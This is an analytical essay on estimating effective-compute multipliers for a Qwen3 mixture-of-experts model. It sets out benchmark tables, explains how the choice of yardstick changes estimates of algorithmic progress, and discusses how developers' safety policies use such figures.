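| MMLU | Exam knowledge | 81.4 | 15.6 | 5.2 |
| MMLU-Redux | Exam knowledge, corrected questions | 81.2 | 18.9 | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam knowledge, harder | 61.5 | 15.2 | 5.1 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level knowledge | 35.7 | 17.4 | 5.8 |
| MMMLU | Exam knowledge, many languages | 81.5 | 19.9 | 6.6 |
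| INCLUDE | Regional knowledge, many languages | 67.0 | 25.8 | 8.6 |
| GPQA | Difficult science | 43.9 | 7.6, 8.5 or 19.8 | 2.5 to 6.6 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning | 81.5 | 14.9 | 5.0 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 91.8 | 12.1 | 4.0 |
| MGSM | School mathematics, many languages | 79.1 | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 59.0 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| EvalPlus | Python programming | 71.5 | 12.7 | 4.2 |
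| MBPP | Short Python programs | 74.4 | 16.6 | 5.5 |
| CRUX-O | Predicting a program's output | 67.2 | 12.4 | 4.1 |
| MultiPL-E | Programming in eight languages | 66.5 | 29.5 | 9.8 |

All of the sparse model's scores fall within the range of the dense models' scores, so no multiplier has to be given as a bound. GPQA has three possible multipliers because the 14-billion dense model did worse on it than the 8-billion one. Without GPQA, the median multiplier is 5.1, which agrees with the developers' summary that their MoE base models perform about as well as dense ones with five times the active parameters.

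The geometric mean of the multiplier is 6.2 for the six tests of exam knowledge, 5.6 for the four programming tests and 3.5 for the three mathematics tests. Mathematics is lower mostly because of MATH. A general weakness at reasoning would also have lowered the multipliers for BBH and programming, but BBH's is nearly the same as MMLU's, and programming is only slightly below exam knowledge.

The experts helped even on MATH, where the same interpolation gives a dense Qwen3 model with 3 billion parameters a score of about 50.5. The MoE model scored 8.5 points higher with the same number of active parameters. On MMLU, it scored 11.9 points higher. The dense model with 32 billion parameters, which is roughly equal to the MoE model in total size, beats it on all 15 tests but used about 11 times the training compute.

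### How far to trust these multipliers

Some of the spread in multipliers is noise. On GSM8K, the MoE model's multiplier is 4.0, but shifting its score by two standard errors in either direction gives anything from 2.9 to 9.9. The upper end is so high because scores on this test are close to the ceiling. Going from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the dense score by less than a point, so a tiny difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute.

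The contrast between MMLU and MATH is firmer because both have thousands of questions. The same margin of two standard errors gives ranges of about 4.5 to 6.4 for MMLU and 1.9 to 2.6 for MATH. These ranges leave out errors in the dense models' scores and differences between training runs, which we can't estimate because there is only one model of each size. The dense models' MATH scores also barely change above 8 billion parameters (60.8, 62.0 and 61.6), which is odd. Whatever held back the larger dense models may have affected the MoE model too.

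The highest multiplier, the smaller MoE model's on MultiPL-E, is the least believable, because the larger MoE model in the same family, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored slightly lower on that test (65.9 against 66.5) despite having about seven times as many active parameters. The larger model's multiplier on MultiPL-E is only 1.2. On 13 of the 15 tests, it beat every dense Qwen3 model, so we can calculate only a lower bound for its multiplier on those tests, which is 32/22, or about 1.5.

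The sizes in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* are also rounded. An active parameter count between 2.5 and 3.5 billion would round to 3 billion, so all the multipliers could be up to 20% higher or 14% lower. This wouldn't change how the tests compare with each other.

Too little width or too little computation per token could explain the low value for MATH, but a shortage of text or a lack of depth can't. The MoE model had about 1,200 training tokens per total parameter, while mathematics scores in the sweep by Nakamura and colleagues peaked at around 20. It also has 48 layers, compared with 36 and 40 in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter dense models. The extra layers may even have raised its reasoning scores, in which case the experts contributed less to those scores.

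The training data probably favored reasoning in all the models. The developers raised the share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic text in the second stage of training, which covered about 5 trillion tokens. A corpus with less of such text might have produced a different gap. None of the 15 tests is a plain test of factual recall like TriviaQA, so the table may understate how much the experts helped with knowledge.

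The dense models are also an unusual reference. The 14-billion-parameter model was trained on about 2,600 tokens per parameter. Under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a dense model of about 160 billion parameters on 3.2 trillion tokens. That model would probably score higher, so these multipliers would shrink if we compared the MoE model with the best dense model for a given training budget. But it would also take more than 50 times as much computation per token to run as the MoE model, which is why developers train small models for so long.

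### The same model against older dense models

The choice of reference can matter as much as the choice of test. Qwen2.5, the previous generation, includes dense models with up to 72 billion parameters. The developers collected twice as many tokens for Qwen3, so a Qwen2.5 model took about half the compute of a Qwen3 model of the same size. Taking this into account, Qwen3-30B-A3B has these multipliers:

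| Test | Compared with dense Qwen3 | Compared with dense Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| BBH | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| MATH | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.1 | More than 12 |
| EvalPlus | 4.2 | More than 12 |

The multiplier for MATH is less than half the one for MMLU in the first column and twice the one for MMLU in the second, although the MoE model is the same in both. The second column combines the effect of the experts with everything else that changed between the generations, including much more synthetic text on mathematics and code. The dense models also improved on MATH, from 49.8 for the 7-billion Qwen2.5 model to 60.8 for the 8-billion Qwen3 model. Someone who saw only the second column might conclude that sparsity is especially good for mathematics.

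Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem in estimates of progress over time. They imagine a series of MoE transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise unchanged. The compute multiplier of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, an older kind of network, but stays at 2 when measured against dense transformers.

The growth in the first case comes from the difference in slope between the two loss curves. In their experiments, the reducible part of the loss fell as compute to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. To match the transformer's loss, an LSTM therefore needs a growing multiple of its compute, and that multiple rises about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the transformer's training compute. By this measure, a developer that trained transformers on more chips would appear to be improving its algorithms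 even if it hadn't changed them.

The zero, however, assumes that the MoE multiplier is 2 at every scale. In the formula from Tian and colleagues, the multiplier for one design rises from 4.6 at 10²⁰ FLOPs to 7.2 at 10²² FLOPs. If training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, this rise amounts to growth of about 15% a year even against dense transformers, which is still far below 63%.

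Their experiments are also evidence against multiplying separate gains. When they measured each change from an LSTM to a modern transformer separately and multiplied the results, they predicted a total gain of 21.7 times, but the gain they measured was 7.9 times. So we can't safely multiply the gain from experts in one study by the gain from better data or optimizers in another and treat the product as a model's effective compute.

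### Putting everything into one number

Estimates of the overall pace of progress have to choose a yardstick too. In their 2024 study of language-model losses, Ho and colleagues used prediction error on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They modeled progress as if better methods multiplied a model's size and data by factors that grow with time:

N_eff = N · exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · exp(β′(Y − Y₀)),

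where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Y the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. The fitted rates give their doubling time for effective compute: 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

This formula fits sparse models awkwardly because it has one parameter count, while an MoE model has two that matter separately, total and active. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their scaling law was made for dense transformers and that other designs may follow different laws, although they expect their main result to hold. They also can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data.

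Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a pooled score. They took 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a single equation to them:

score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The formula allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks, which is useful because few models have been tested on the same set.

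To convert capability into compute, the researchers estimated how much capability rises with training compute when nothing else changes. They used three families of dense Llama models, in which C_m rose by k for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, and k averaged 0.168. Among leading models, capability at a given amount of compute rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

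That conversion is very sensitive to k, which appears inside an exponential. On this scale, GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, 2.65. With the average k, the difference corresponds to about 28 times as much compute. With the value from the Llama 2 family (0.20), it corresponds to 16 times as much, and with the value from Llama 3.1 (0.12), more than 100 times. The yearly estimate is just as uncertain, ranging from no reduction to a 50-fold reduction.

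Other yardsticks give other rates:

| Estimate | What counts as the same result | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss on web text, relative to LSTMs | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on Wikipedia and Penn Treebank | About 2.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability pooled from 38 benchmarks | 6 times |

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher figure, about 60 times a year. This analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, uses a different pooled index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and looks at the least compute any model has used to reach a given level. Epoch AI found values from 1.1 to 300 times a year in its own review of such estimates.

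The methods differ in more than their yardsticks, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the difference between loss and benchmarks. But there is good reason to expect benchmark-based rates to be higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post critical of these estimates, points out that carefully chosen training data probably improves benchmark scores without a similar improvement in perplexity. In the Qwen comparison, newer data and methods tripled the apparent multiplier of the same sparse model on MATH, which suggests how large this effect can be.

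### Reasoning training as a second case

Reasoning training, like the use of experts, has an uneven multiplier. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute. They used it to calculate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They estimated about 9 times as much on a set of difficult science questions and around 10 times overall, though the multiplier varied widely between tests and models.

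On about a tenth of the benchmarks checked, reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones, which implies a multiplier of about 1. GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative writing showed little sign of improvement. The gains were larger in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. For one Claude model, the multiplier on a mathematics competition was four times the multiplier on science questions.

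This pattern is roughly the opposite of the one for experts, at least in competition mathematics. Two models could therefore have the same pooled score, one because it stores more knowledge and the other because it reasons at greater length. A single figure for effective compute would not distinguish between them.

The reasoning estimate also includes computation done when the model answers, not during training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens per answer as its predecessor, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to this longer thinking. The Qwen3 multipliers avoid most of this problem because they come from base models tested in the same way, although a dense model still does more computation per token than the MoE model when it answers.

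### Is one number good enough?

A single index is reasonable partly because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, so models' ranks in one area help a lot in predicting their ranks in another.

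Pooling also limits the effect of flukes. A multiplier of 9.8 from MultiPL-E would be badly misleading alone, but as one of 14 values it hardly moves the median. In the Rosetta Stone study, Ho and colleagues found that pooled capability was a better predictor than most single benchmarks of how long a software task models could complete. It explained 85% of the variation in task length, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

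However, Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises correlations between benchmarks with sparse data over a long period. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large common factor in benchmark scores and a second, much smaller one of borderline statistical significance. The second factor was associated with being better at agentic tasks and worse at vision and perhaps mathematics.

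Benchmark scores can be highly correlated across models and still give different compute multipliers for the same model, as the Qwen3 models show. Among the six dense models, nearly every score rises with size, so the benchmarks rank them almost identically. Yet the same benchmarks give the MoE model multipliers from 2.2 to 9.8. Correlations across existing models mostly reflect what happens when developers improve everything at once, so they don't show that a particular change, such as adding experts, improves every skill by the same amount.

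An index also depends on its mix of benchmarks. Suppose we take the geometric mean of the Qwen3 multipliers, using 6.2 for each knowledge test and 3.5 for each mathematics test. The result is 5.6 with ten knowledge tests and two mathematics tests, but 3.8 with those numbers swapped. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own method, where splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. They also think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI maintains a live version of the index, built from 41 benchmarks, and its balance will shift as old tests fall out of use and new ones are added.

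These problems may be tolerable for tracking the general pace of AI over several years, because differences between skills are small next to the total change. They matter more for comparing two models from the same year or estimating the gain from a single innovation.

### What to report, and how policies have used it

A figure for effective compute is only useful if readers could in principle work it out again. That takes more than the multiplier. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, two complete entries would look like this:

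| | Knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Actual training compute | 6.5 × 10²³ FLOPs | 6.5 × 10²³ FLOPs |
| Reference models | Dense Qwen3 base models | Dense Qwen3 base models |
| Held equal | 36 trillion training tokens | 36 trillion training tokens |
| Test and prompt | MMLU, five examples | MATH, four examples with written reasoning |
| Multiplier, with sampling range | 5.2 (4.5 to 6.4) | 2.2 (1.9 to 2.6) |
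| Effective compute | 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs | 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs |

For a reasoning model, the entry would also need a limit on how much the model may write before it answers. If the yardstick is loss, the entry should name the text used to measure it, since the compute savings that Artetxe and colleagues measured fell from 8–16 times on familiar text to 2–4 times on the Pile. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) labels his figure clearly. He reports a combined multiplier of about 3.5 for three common improvements to a small transformer, and states that he and his colleagues measured it by pretraining loss, "not downstream capabilities".

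It also helps to keep hardware gains out of the multiplier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company whose chips run at 60% of their top speed. When the company buys more chips, the larger system runs at only 40% until its engineers bring it back to 60%. If the company counts that recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, it counts the same improvement twice.

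The choice of yardstick also matters for AI developers' safety policies. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a fourfold rise in effective compute triggered safety tests. If a developer had replaced a dense 3-billion-parameter model with Qwen3-30B-A3B at the same training compute, the rise would have been more than fourfold on MMLU, almost exactly fourfold on GSM8K, and well below fourfold on MATH. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets, but the result would still have depended on the mix, since the two mixes of knowledge and mathematics tests above give 5.6 and 3.8. The threefold efficiency gain in version 3.4, which has no stated yardstick, would be too low for this model on MMLU and too high on MATH.
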